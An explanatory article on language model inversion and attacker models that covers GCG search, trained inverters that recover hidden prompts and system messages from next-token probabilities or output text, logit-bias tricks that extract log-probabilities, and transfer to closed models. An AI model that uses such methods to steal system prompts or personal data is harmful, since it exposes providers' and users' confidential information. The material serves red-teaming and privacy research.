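# Trained models that find prompts: language model inversion and learned attackers

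## Finding a prompt by search and by a trained model

Language model inversion is the task of inferring the prompt that led a language model to produce a given output. A related task, behaviour elicitation, is finding a prompt that produces a desired output. For both tasks, researchers can either run a new search for each output or train a second language model to read the output and write a prompt.

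People look for such prompts for both good and bad reasons. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) lists stealing hidden system prompts and leaking personal data among the bad ones, and detecting backdoors and defending providers against people who falsely attribute an output to their model among the good ones. Developers also look for prompts that draw out unwanted behaviour so that they can train the model not to show it, a practice called red-teaming. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) built the prompt-writing model in *AdvPrompter* for this purpose.

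### Tokens and the forward problem

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and that of the newer Qwen-2.5 family has 151,936. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each entry a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer continuation is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after some prompt, and then gives a full stop 0.8, the continuation "Paris." has probability 0.4. Long products become very small, so practitioners instead add the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities. Some commercial interfaces return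 these along with the text.

To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt always yields the same output. Otherwise the software draws each token at random from the distribution, so the prompt determines only how probable each output is.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the forward problem of getting an output from a prompt with the backward problem of finding a prompt that produces a given output. The forward problem takes about one run of the model per output token, but no part of a language model runs backward from output to prompt. Forward runs still help, because anyone who can query the target model (the model under study) can feed it prompts, keep the outputs, and collect as many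 worked examples of the backward problem as the budget allows.

### Two inverse problems

The backward problem is two problems that are often confused. In recovery, the task is to identify the prompt somebody actually used, and only that prompt is correct, even if many others would have produced the same output. In elicitation, the task is to find any prompt x that makes the target model produce a chosen output y, whether or not anyone has used that prompt before. Li and colleagues write the ideal solution as the x that maximizes p(y | x). A model trained for recovery is called an inverter, while one trained for elicitation is called an attacker model, even when the person training it works on the developer's own safety team.

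A small invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the output is "Paris" and only three prompts could have led to it: a question about the capital of France, a question about which city hosted the 2024 Olympics, and an instruction to repeat the word "Paris". Each prompt's prior is its probability before the output is seen, and its likelihood is the probability that the target model answers "Paris" to it. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the sum of these products over the three prompts, here 0.88, to give the posterior, which is the prompt's probability once the output is known.

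| Prompt | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Host of the 2024 Olympics | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Repeat "Paris" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The question about the capital is the best guess for someone trying to recover the prompt, though it will be wrong about two times in five. If the goal is only to make the model output "Paris", the best choice is the request to repeat the word, which always works even though it is the least likely of the three prompts to be the true source.

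The training objective of Li and colleagues can serve either aim, depending on its weights. It rewards prompts that make the output probable, with a bonus for variety and a penalty for prompts to which the target model assigns low probability. When the bonus and the penalty both have weight 1, the ideal trained model samples prompts exactly from the posterior. When both weights are lowered to β, the ideal distribution becomes proportional to prior × likelihood^(1/β). With β = 0.05 in the example, the probability of the request to repeat rises from 11 to 57 per cent and overtakes that of the question about the capital. As β approaches zero, the probability of the prompt most likely to produce the output approaches 1.

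The difficulty of recovering a prompt depends heavily on what the observer sees. If an interface returned the probability of "Paris" as well as the word, a value of 0.9 would identify the question about the capital, since the other two prompts give 0.8 and 1.0. Skapars and colleagues tested how much such scores help on a 33-million-parameter model, using strings of one to ten random tokens as the hidden prompts. Their search method recovered 79.5 per cent of the strings exactly from the full next-token scores at a single output position. Given 25 tokens of output text and no scores, it recovered 3.6 per cent. Some of that drop may come from searches that found nothing. But the text-only objective also does not distinguish the original prompt from another prompt that yields the same words, and no amount of computing would fix that.

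### Searching afresh for each output

There are too many possible prompts to try them all. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens, and Paulus and colleagues give 100,000^20, or 10^100, as a typical size for the space. Per-instance search therefore needs a way to choose which prompts to try. The usual method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced and which later work on both inverse problems uses as a baseline. GCG starts from an arbitrary string and changes it to reduce a loss, the negative log-probability of the wanted output. One backward pass through the target model estimates how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed at each position in the string. GCG shortlists the most promising tokens at each position, randomly draws a batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists, runs the target model on each candidate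 to get its true loss, keeps the best candidate, and repeats.

The test runs are needed because the gradient gives only a rough estimate. It describes the effect of a tiny change, while swapping a token is a discrete jump. *ADAPT* (2026), which covers the harmless use of such searches to find text that activates a chosen feature inside a model, works on the assumption that the gradient predicts the effect of the swap. Zou and colleagues report that the test runs take up by far the most computation. In a toy setting with a two-token vocabulary, *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) counts one backward pass per round plus the forward passes for every candidate, and halts the run when no single swap improves the score, even though a better prompt may exist two swaps away.

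GCG became the standard baseline because it outperformed earlier optimizers. On Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, Zou and colleagues used it to elicit 88 of 100 target strings word for word. AutoPrompt, which GCG extends, elicited 25, and two other optimizers elicited none. However, GCG needs the target model's weights to compute gradients, and its prompts tend to be gibberish. In the terms of the Paris example, such a prompt has a high likelihood but a very low prior probability, so it may elicit an output very well while being useless as a guess about what a person typed.

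A search produces one string for one target and has to start over for the next. Zou and colleagues reduce this repeated work by optimizing a single string that serves many requests at once. Paulus and colleagues object that a fixed string cannot adapt to the request it accompanies, so they use a model that writes a different string for each request.

### Learning the map from output to prompt

That alternative is an instance of amortized optimization, which spreads the computation needed for search over time. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) starts from a family of related problems, each specified by a context. For prompts, the context is an output y, and the problem is to find the prompt x that minimizes some loss f(x; y). The solution map takes each y to its best x. An amortized method trains a model to approximate this map over a distribution of contexts, so that solving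 a new problem takes one prediction.

Amos distinguishes two ways to train the model. Regression takes contexts with known solutions and penalizes the distance between the model's prediction and the solution. Objective-based training needs no known solutions because it adjusts the model to lower the loss f of its prediction. Regression never has to evaluate f, which helps when f takes a lot of compute, but it requires finding the solutions first and struggles when a context has several good ones. Objective-based training handles several solutions easily, but it can get stuck in a local optimum and often needs gradients of f.

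A prompt-finding problem usually has several good solutions. Amos mentions handling this by training a model to predict a distribution over candidate solutions, which a language model already does. The training signal largely decides which inverse problem the model solves. If it is trained on pairs from ordinary use, in the proportions of the Paris example, it learns to answer "Paris" with the question about the capital 61 per cent of the time, which is that question's posterior probability. A model trained purely on the probability of the output learns to ask for repetition. If the solved examples come from a search rather than from use, the model learns to imitate the search, including its strengths and blind spots.

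Amos sets out the theory for continuous solutions, such as the torques on a robot's joints. Prompts are discrete, so no gradient passes directly through the choice of a token. Paulus and colleagues call this a central obstacle to training an attacker model end to end. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a gradient, and neither does alternating between searching for better prompts and training the attacker on the results.

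The appeal of a trained model is its speed after training. In one of Amos's examples, from image modelling, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. Paulus and colleagues report that a trained model takes seconds to produce a prompt, while search takes twenty minutes or more. Neither comparison includes the time spent training the model.

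In Amos's terms, a fully amortized model does not evaluate the objective after training. A semi-amortized model still does, and refines its answer step by step. A simpler hybrid uses the trained model's guess as the starting point for an ordinary search. The two approaches therefore overlap. Someone who samples a hundred prompts from an attacker model and tests each on the target is also doing a small amount of search.

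### What a trained model loses

A model that predicts solutions will usually do worse than a solver that works on each problem separately. The vocabulary for this shortfall comes from the variational autoencoder, a model that represents each image by a short hidden code. Its encoder network takes an image and predicts a distribution over the codes that could have produced it. Statisticians used to fit this distribution separately for each data point, and the encoder amortizes that work across data points. The parallel with prompts is close, with the image corresponding to the output, the code to the prompt, and the encoder to the inverter.

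Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured how much quality is lost by using an encoder instead of fitting each image individually. They trained an encoder, then replaced its outputs with distributions optimized for each image, within the same family of distributions. The resulting difference in quality is the amortization gap. They measured it separately from the approximation gap, the error that remains even after individual fitting because no member of the family matches the true posterior. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the two gaps were about equal. On a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, the amortization gap was 37 nats (units of natural logarithm) and the approximation gap was 15. Both figures are for training images, so unfamiliar data did not contribute to them.

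An encoder can do worse still on unfamiliar data. In *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) define the generalization gap as how far an encoder falls short of individual fitting on new images, assuming for the sake of analysis that it matches individual fitting on every training image. Remedies for the amortization gap and the generalization gap can conflict, so it matters which one an encoder has. In experiments by Cremer and colleagues, a larger encoder shrank the amortization gap, but it overfitted and did worse on held-out images than a smaller encoder paired with a more flexible family of distributions. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends limiting the encoder's capacity. Zhang and colleagues instead used the image model to generate extra training images. The equivalent for prompts is to run the target model forwards on new prompts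 to produce more training data.

Both terms also apply to prompts, with gaps measured in success rates instead of nats. Suppose search elicits 90 of 100 outputs from the training set and an attacker model elicits 75 of the same 100. The amortization gap is then 15 points. Suppose also that the attacker model elicits 60 of 100 new outputs. The new outputs may simply be harder to elicit, so the drop from 75 to 60 is not necessarily a generalization gap. If search elicits only 80 of them, the attacker model's shortfall relative to search has grown from 15 points to 20, and the generalization gap is that 5-point increase.

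The comparison is also less reliable for prompts than for images. Fitting a smooth distribution to each image individually gets close to the best available answer, but search over prompts may not. The amortization gap for prompts is therefore measured against the best prompt that search happened to find, and it can be negative. Li and colleagues report attacker models that beat GCG by a wide margin on a standard set of targets, but this reflects GCG's weakness as a reference as much as the trained models' strength.

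### How many tries

Since an attacker model writes prompts cheaply, a low success rate per prompt need not matter much. Let the hit rate α be the probability that one sampled prompt succeeds on a given target. A single try fails with probability 1 − α, and N independent tries all fail with probability (1 − α)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − α)^N.

For a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, the number of independent tries N must be at least ln 0.1 / ln(1 − α), where α is the chance of success on each try. That is 114 tries for α = 0.02 and 2,302 for α = 0.001. For small α, it is about 2.3/α. An attacker model that rarely succeeds on a single try can therefore be quite effective if queries are cheap and nobody blocks the account.

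The formula holds for one target with one hit rate. Papers usually report ASR@k, the share of targets on which at least one of k prompts succeeds, and putting an average hit rate into the formula overstates ASR@k. Suppose half the targets have a hit rate of 0.04 and the other half have zero. The average is 0.02, for which the formula gives an ASR@114 of about 90 per cent. The true figure is about 50 per cent, and further tries will hardly raise it. Mode collapse, the narrowing of an attacker model to one or a few strategies, can produce this pattern, because the favoured strategy may succeed quickly on some targets and never on the rest. Li and colleagues saw some training runs collapse into prompts that mostly told the target model to repeat the wanted text.

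Repeated tries also make a false success more likely when scoring is imperfect. A program can check for an exact string like "Paris" without error, but a more loosely defined behaviour needs a judge, which is a model or rule that decides whether the response shows the behaviour. If the judge wrongly passes one response in a thousand, independently each time, 2,302 tries against a target that never shows the behaviour have a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one reported success.

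## Recovering a hidden prompt from next-token probabilities

In Llama 2, an open model family from 2023, the next-token probabilities form a vector of 32,000 numbers. Although they describe only the next token, they contain enough information about earlier words for a trained inverter to reconstruct many prompts exactly.

### What one probability vector retains

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, swapped synonyms to test whether next-token probabilities retain a trace of earlier words. They took 100 paragraphs from Wikipedia, had GPT-4 replace one of the first ten words in each with a close synonym, and ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both versions. They compared the two resulting probability vectors using two measures. KL divergence weights each token's change by its probability, so the most probable tokens dominate it. The second measure counts how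 many bits differ between the vectors at 16-bit precision, so a very improbable token counts as much as any other.

As the swapped word got further back in the text, the KL divergence could fall towards zero while many bits of the probabilities still differed. A distant synonym hardly affects which word comes next, but it slightly changes the probabilities of words the model will almost never output.

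Differing bits show that a trace of the prompt exists, but not that the prompt can be recovered from it. To show that it can, Morris and colleagues trained an inverter.

### The first inverter for probability vectors

In this setting, a service places a hidden prompt before the user's text. The observer cannot see the target model's weights or activations, but can run the model on other prompts and record the resulting next-token probability vectors. Morris and colleagues gathered 2.33 million instructions from public collections into a set called Instructions-2M, and paired each instruction with the vector the target model produced for it. About 1.8 million of the instructions come from one collection, LaMini.

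The inverter built by Morris and colleagues is T5-base, a pretrained model with 222 million parameters. Its encoder takes a sequence of 768-number vectors, normally one per token, and its decoder generates text. A list of 32,000 log-probabilities does not fit that input format. In a scaled-down training run, projecting the whole list to one such vector destroyed most of the information, lowering the score for overlap with the true prompt from 38.5 to 4.1 out of 100. Morris and colleagues therefore split the list into 42 consecutive pieces of 768 entries, padding the last with zeros. A separate small network converts each piece, and the encoder processes the 42 results as if they were a text of 42 tokens. The decoder then generates a guess at the prompt. The training is regression in Amos's terms.

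Morris and colleagues held out 1 per cent of the instructions for testing and added two sets of prompts from outside the training distribution. One set contains coding instructions, and the other, Anthropic HH, contains prompts people wrote to probe a chatbot's helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives results for the base model and Llama 2 Chat, the version its developers trained further for conversation. Exact match is the percentage of prompts recovered perfectly. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures overlap in short runs of words. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of guessed tokens that occur in the true prompt and the share of true tokens that occur in the guess.

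| Target model | Test prompts | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Instructions-2M | 26.6 | 59.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Coding instructions | 10.5 | 46.2 | 74.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Anthropic HH | 6.3 | 25.1 | 55.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Instructions-2M | 23.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Coding instructions | 8.2 | 44.4 | 73.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Anthropic HH | 6.6 | 25.6 | 54.2 |

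On coding instructions, the inverter still found most of the right words but recovered the whole prompt much less often. On Anthropic HH, its guesses were also too long, averaging 39.5 tokens when the true prompts averaged 17.9.

It takes much less work to ask the target model to repeat what came before. Morris and colleagues tried 20 hand-written requests. On the base model, the best request recovered 61.5 per cent of the coding instructions exactly and 64.5 per cent of the Anthropic HH prompts, far more than the inverter did. However, they picked that request after seeing the test results. On Llama 2 Chat, none of the 20 recovered any prompt exactly. The inverter was therefore most useful where the target model would not repeat its prompt when asked.

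### What the inverter loses, and how it fills the gap

When Morris and colleagues planted personal details in prompts to the base model, the inverter recovered 76 to 87 per cent of the countries, depending on the source of the details, but only 1.4 per cent of the surnames. One test prompt mentioned that John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* appeared in 1937 and asked whether he won the Nobel Prize that year. The inverter returned a question of the same form about the Pulitzer Prize and J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, with that book's correct publication year, 1951. The raw probabilities favoured neither title, so the inverter had apparently taken the question's structure from the vector and the details from its own prior over prompts.

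Removing tokens from the probability vector hurt recovery more than their probabilities would suggest. The 1,000 most likely tokens carry 98 per cent of the probability on average, yet an inverter trained and tested on those alone lost 45 per cent of its BLEU score. The unlikely tokens are not especially informative individually. In a separate test, the inverter relied more on the likely tokens, and the least likely tokens were only slightly more useful than a random selection of the same size. But it recovered little of the prompt until nearly the whole vector was restored.

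Scaled-down experiments also varied the sizes of the inverter and its target separately. BLEU stayed between 38.4 and 39.4 across GPT-2 targets from 117 million to 1.56 billion parameters. With the target fixed, enlarging the inverter from 60 million to 738 million parameters raised BLEU from 38.5 to 47.8. Both inverters received the same vectors, so at least part of the smaller one's shortfall came from the inverter rather than from information missing from the vectors.

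### Why the vector compresses

A list of 32,000 numbers per token is bulky, and the inverter of Morris and colleagues used only one per prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to use many per prompt, called prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), which relies on how a language model produces its probabilities.

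The last step of the computation starts from a hidden state h, a vector of D numbers. In Llama 2 7B, D is 4,096. The model stores a vector w_i, also of length D, for each token i in the vocabulary, and the token's score (its logit) is the dot product w_i · h. To turn scores into probabilities, the model exponentiates them and divides by their sum Z, so that

log p_i = w_i · h − log Z.

All V scores are thus linear functions of the same D numbers, and the possible score vectors fill only a D-dimensional subspace of the V-dimensional space they sit in. The term log Z spoils the linearity, since it depends on h in a complicated way, but it is the same for every token. Choosing one reference token r and subtracting its log-probability cancels it:

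log p_i − log p_r = (w_i − w_r) · h.

This is the additive log-ratio transform. For D different tokens, it gives D linear equations in the D unknown entries of h. If the equations are independent, the D log-ratios determine h, and the remaining log-probabilities add no further information.

For example, suppose that in a small invented model h = (2, −1) and four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Their scores are 2, −1, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.644, 0.032, 0.237 and 0.087. With the fourth token as reference, the log-ratios of the first two are ln(0.644/0.087) = 2 and ln(0.032/0.087) = −1, which are the coordinates of h. The third log-ratio is 1, the sum of the other two, because the third token's vector is the sum of the first two vectors.

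An observer without the weights does not know the vectors w_i, so they can recover h only up to an unknown linear transformation. This matters little, because the transformation is the same for every prompt and the inverter can learn to use the transformed h. However, the chosen tokens should have sufficiently different vectors. Nazir and colleagues got better results from a random set of D + 100 tokens than from the first D in the vocabulary, probably because some of the early entries are nearly redundant.

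The derivation also explains why unlikely tokens were worth keeping: a token with a probability of one in a billion gives a linear reading of the hidden state just as a common one does. Morris and colleagues needed nearly the whole vector even though D + 1 entries suffice. One likely reason is that the top 1,000 tokens differ from prompt to prompt, which changes the linear relation between the kept entries and h. PILS avoids this by always using the same tokens.

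To check the compression, Nazir and colleagues trained an inverter that reads a single compressed vector. It recovered 27.0 per cent of held-out prompts exactly for the Llama 2 base model, against 26.6 per cent for the inverter that reads all 32,000 entries.

### Reading several generation steps

Compressing each vector to about an eighth of its size lets the inverter take in vectors from many consecutive output tokens. Nazir and colleagues again used T5-base and the Instructions-2M prompts. They had the target model generate greedily and fed the encoder one compressed vector per generated token, through a small adapter network that matches the two models' dimensions.

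The next table shows exact recovery from Llama 2 Chat, in per cent. Its first row repeats the earlier inverter's results for comparison.

| Input to the inverter | Steps in training | Steps in testing | Instructions-2M | Coding instructions | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 1 | 1 | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Compressed (PILS) | 1 | 1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Compressed (PILS) | 16 | 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
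| Compressed (PILS) | 16 | 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| Compressed (PILS) | 32 | 32 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| Compressed (PILS) | 32 | 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

The two inverters trained on 16 steps are the same model, given 16 steps at test time in one case and 32 in the other. The extra steps more than doubled its exact recoveries on coding instructions. The gains eventually level off, and an inverter trained on a single step did not benefit from being given more. Nazir and colleagues suggest that T5 can handle the longer input because it encodes the relative positions of its inputs and was originally trained on longer sequences.

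More steps help because the model keeps drawing on the prompt as it generates a response. The hidden state after the first output token only has to support a single prediction, and the model may not retrieve the information it needs for a later sentence until it reaches that sentence. Nazir and colleagues followed one recovery step by step and found that some prompt words became recoverable only late. Sometimes this coincided with a related word in the response, as when "afraid" became recoverable after the model output "fear". The link was less obvious in other cases, such as when "felt" became recoverable as the model output "have".

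Base models often repeat the prompt verbatim, while chat models tend to paraphrase it. This helps to explain why base models are easier to invert. With 16 training steps and 32 test steps, PILS recovered 35.4 per cent of the Anthropic HH prompts from the Llama 2 base model but only 9.9 per cent from the chat version. It also explains why a plain request for the prompt is still hard to beat on the base model, where the best hand-written request recovered 64.5 per cent of the same prompts.

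Newer chat training may make recovery harder still. On Llama 3 Instruct, PILS recovered 32.6 per cent of the held-out instructions exactly, 21.6 per cent of the coding instructions and 5.1 per cent of the Anthropic HH prompts. On Llama 2 Chat, with the same numbers of steps, it recovered 45.4, 56.7 and 9.9 per cent. Nazir and colleagues attribute the drop to Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training. However, they trained the Llama 3 inverter for 50 passes over the data instead of 100, so some of the difference may come from the shorter training.

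System messages, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, were harder to recover than ordinary prompts. Nazir and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat "Who are you?" and inverted its answer. On two collections of real system prompts, token F1 was 38.3 and 34.1, compared with 88.9 on held-out instructions. Fine-tuning the inverter on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 50.7 and 43.7. Even then, the recovered text shared many words with the hidden message but did not reproduce it.

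### How many log-probabilities an observer needs

Anyone can read all the next-token probabilities of an open model, but a commercial interface usually shows only a few. Morris and colleagues describe a way to recover the rest when the interface lets users add a bias to a token's score. Under greedy decoding, the smallest bias that makes the model output an unlikely token equals the gap between that token's log-probability and the most likely token's. A binary search finds this bias, halving the remaining range with each query. These gaps are sufficient for PILS because it uses only differences between log-probabilities.

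Even so, each token needs its own search, so the number of queries grows with the number of tokens. A full vector for GPT-3.5 Turbo has 100,277 entries. Nazir and colleagues estimate that PILS needs about 4,600 of them for each generation step, based on an outside estimate of the model's hidden size. If each search took 16 queries, that would be about 74,000 queries instead of 1.6 million.

This reduction is per step, however, and the best results above use many steps. PILS needs fewer log-probabilities than a single full vector only up to 21 steps. At 64 steps it would need about 294,000, nearly three times as many as the older method. Comparing one full vector with 16 compressed ones is fairer because they need similar numbers of log-probabilities. The full vector recovered 23.4 per cent of held-out instructions from Llama 2 Chat, and the compressed ones recovered 40.5 per cent.

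Those figures are for recovering one prompt and exclude the training data. Two million prompts, with 16 steps each and 4,600 values per step, require about 150 billion log-probabilities, too many to extract in practice by binary search. Nazir and colleagues trained against open models. A training run took about a week on four graphics cards, and the saved vectors filled more than 500 gigabytes. A provider can also stop this extraction by removing the bias setting, though users would lose some functionality.

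### Moving an inverter to another model

Because training data is hard to collect from a closed model, an attacker would prefer to train the inverter on an open model and then use it on the closed one. Morris and colleagues' inverter can transfer only to models with the same vocabulary, since each position in its input stands for a particular token. Moving it from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model to the 13-billion-parameter one lowered token F1 from 77.7 to 54.9, and moving it between the chat models of the same sizes lowered the score from 75.8 to 43.6.

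The compressed representation helps get around the vocabulary problem. Nazir and colleagues take the tokens that the old and new models share and use least squares to find the hidden state of the old model that best reproduces the new model's log-probabilities on them. They then feed this hidden state into the inverter as usual. Llama 2 shares 24,184 of its 32,000 tokens with Mistral, an open model from another developer, and 9,651 with Llama 3, so there are more than enough equations to determine the hidden state.

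The method runs, but PILS performs poorly on the new model. When trained on Llama 2 7B Chat and transferred to Mistral 7B Instruct, it scored a token F1 of 37.7 on held-out instructions, compared with 84.2 on the model it was trained for. Output2prompt, an inverter that reads only generated text, scored 61.0 on the same transfer. Nazir and colleagues suspect that PILS learns features specific to one model's probabilities, while an inverter limited to text has to learn more general ones. Matching the probabilities on shared tokens also doesn't guarantee that the two models encode a prompt in the same way.

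### When the inverse is unique

An exact-match rate of 51 per cent doesn't show whether the remaining prompts are impossible to recover or whether a better inverter could recover them. In a result relevant to this question, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token of a standard transformer language model (the architecture behind all the models above). "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of starting weights.

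In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because the transformer's components are. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. They construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution therefore give the two prompts different states with probability one. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the same holds for all pairs at once. Gradient descent preserves this property because its steps do not map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero.

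In experiments consistent with the theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same final state in any model they tested.

The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt using the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of the prompt, taken from one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. Once the first token is known, it finds the second the same way from the state at the second position, and so on. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt.

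This method searches separately for each prompt and needs no training. It succeeds because the states at successive positions let it recover the prompt one token at a time. An observer outside an interface has neither those states nor the weights. A full probability vector gives at most the final state, up to the linear transformation described earlier. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the prompt can in principle be recovered from the final state alone, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

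### Why a unique answer can still be hard to learn

The uniqueness result plausibly carries over to the log-ratios that PILS takes as input, since they too are analytic functions of the weights. If it does, an exact vector has likelihood 1 under the true prompt and 0 under every other, so the posterior puts all its probability on the true prompt and the prior no longer matters. A perfect inverter would not have returned Salinger for the Steinbeck vector. The inverter's errors would then come from its amortization and generalization gaps, described in the previous section, or from rounding of the vector.

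Adding vectors from later generation steps raised exact recovery on Llama 2 Chat from 24 to 51 per cent, which fits this reading. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole response and all its vectors, so if the first vector already identifies the prompt, the later ones add no new information about it. They must have made the same information easier for the inverter to use.

Unique states can also be very close together. A trained inverter learns from a couple of million prompts and has to generalize to those in between. If two prompts differ in one surname and their vectors differ only in distant decimal places, the inverter has to produce different outputs for nearly identical inputs, and its training data may not contain examples from which it can learn this. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured the smallest change in the final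 state per changed token in Llama 3 and Qwen models. For the hardest pairs of prompts, this change shrank as prompts grew longer and as the states were stored at lower precision. He found no identical states at full precision or at 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits.

Rounding makes some collisions unavoidable when prompts are long enough. A final state of Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values, while there are more than 2^67,000 possible prompts of 4,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000. The theorem avoids this by treating weights and states as exact real numbers. The prompts in these experiments are too short for this counting argument to apply.

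Better access to the model makes prompts much easier to recover, for both trained inverters and search. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained an inverter on whole trajectories of GPT-2 hidden states, and it recovered 94 per cent of the prompts exactly. After he added noise tailored to the model's sensitivity, it recovered none.

Search can also fail when every hidden state is available and only one prompt matches them. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, adjusted a continuous stand-in for each token of a GPT-2 prompt and converted it to a real token only at the end. This recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the limit on optimization steps and checking up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000 raised the figure to 97.5 per cent. Most of the earlier failures were near misses, typically on common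 function words, whose vectors lie close together. SIPIT, which tests real tokens throughout, recovered every prompt in their comparison and was at least 27 times as fast.

Uniqueness makes a guess easy to check. Słowikowski and Majewski could tell a failed recovery from a successful one without knowing the prompt, because a wrong token left a mismatch in the hidden states many orders of magnitude larger than rounding error. An observer who has only probabilities can do something similar by running the target model on the recovered prompt and comparing the resulting probability vector with the observed one. Morris and colleagues tried to use this comparison to improve the guess. They trained a second model to produce a corrected prompt from the observed vector, a first guess and the vector that the guess produced. The BLEU score was 58.7 after one correction, about the same as the original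 inverter's 59.2, and fell to 56.4 after five rounds.

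## Recovering a prompt from output text alone

Most chat services show users only the text a model generates, so an inverter for this setting has to work from the sampled tokens without their probabilities. According to Skapars and colleagues, no existing method does this reliably. Some errors come from the inverters, but others are unavoidable because different prompts can produce the same text.

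### Why text may not identify the prompt

In an example from Morris and colleagues, a model outputs "Bogota", and an inverter might guess that the prompt asked about the capital of Colombia. Other prompts would get the same answer, so even a perfect inverter would sometimes be wrong. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an arithmetic example in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, where "3-1" and "1+1" both yield "2".

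Different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, as the previous section explained, but sampling hides most of the difference. Suppose a target model answers "Bogotá" with probability 0.99 to one prompt and 0.98 to another, and otherwise answers "I don't know". Someone who can read the probabilities can tell the prompts apart immediately, but someone who sees only the answers has to estimate how often "I don't know" appears. It typically takes about 600 to 740 answers, depending on which prompt is the true one, before the evidence favours that prompt by ten to one. Under greedy decoding, the model always answers "Bogotá" to both prompts, so repeating the query doesn't help.

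A long answer narrows down the possible prompts because models tend to restate parts of the question. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) shows three answers from Llama 2 Chat to a question about which of solar energy, wind energy and coal is nonrenewable. All three name coal and explain what "nonrenewable" means, and one refers to "the options given". A reader can infer a multiple-choice question about nonrenewable resources. But none of the answers mentions solar or wind energy, so an inverter would have to guess those options from its prior. One answer also labels coal as option D, although the question listed only three options.

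System prompts can contain instructions that ordinary outputs never reveal. Zhang and colleagues describe a chatbot told to act as a historical analyst until the user types a keyword, and then as a futurist. An observer who doesn't know the keyword sees only the analyst's answers, no matter how many they collect.

### What counts as a recovery

When several prompts fit an output, the usual measures of success can give the same guess very different scores. The table below scores four invented guesses at the prompt "What is the capital of Colombia?", given the output "Bogotá". Token F1 is calculated here on whole words.

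| Guess | Exact match | Token F1 | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Colombia? | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
| Name the capital city of Colombia. | No | 0.67 | Yes |
| What is the capital of Bolivia? | No | 0.83 | No |
| Repeat the word Bogotá. | No | 0.20 | Yes |

Under exact match, a recovered prompt that harmlessly paraphrases the original counts as a failure. Token overlap can give that paraphrase a lower score than a question about the wrong country. Checking whether the recovered prompt reproduces the output is a fair test for elicitation, but a prompt that asks the model to repeat the output word would also pass, even though it reveals nothing about what the person asked.

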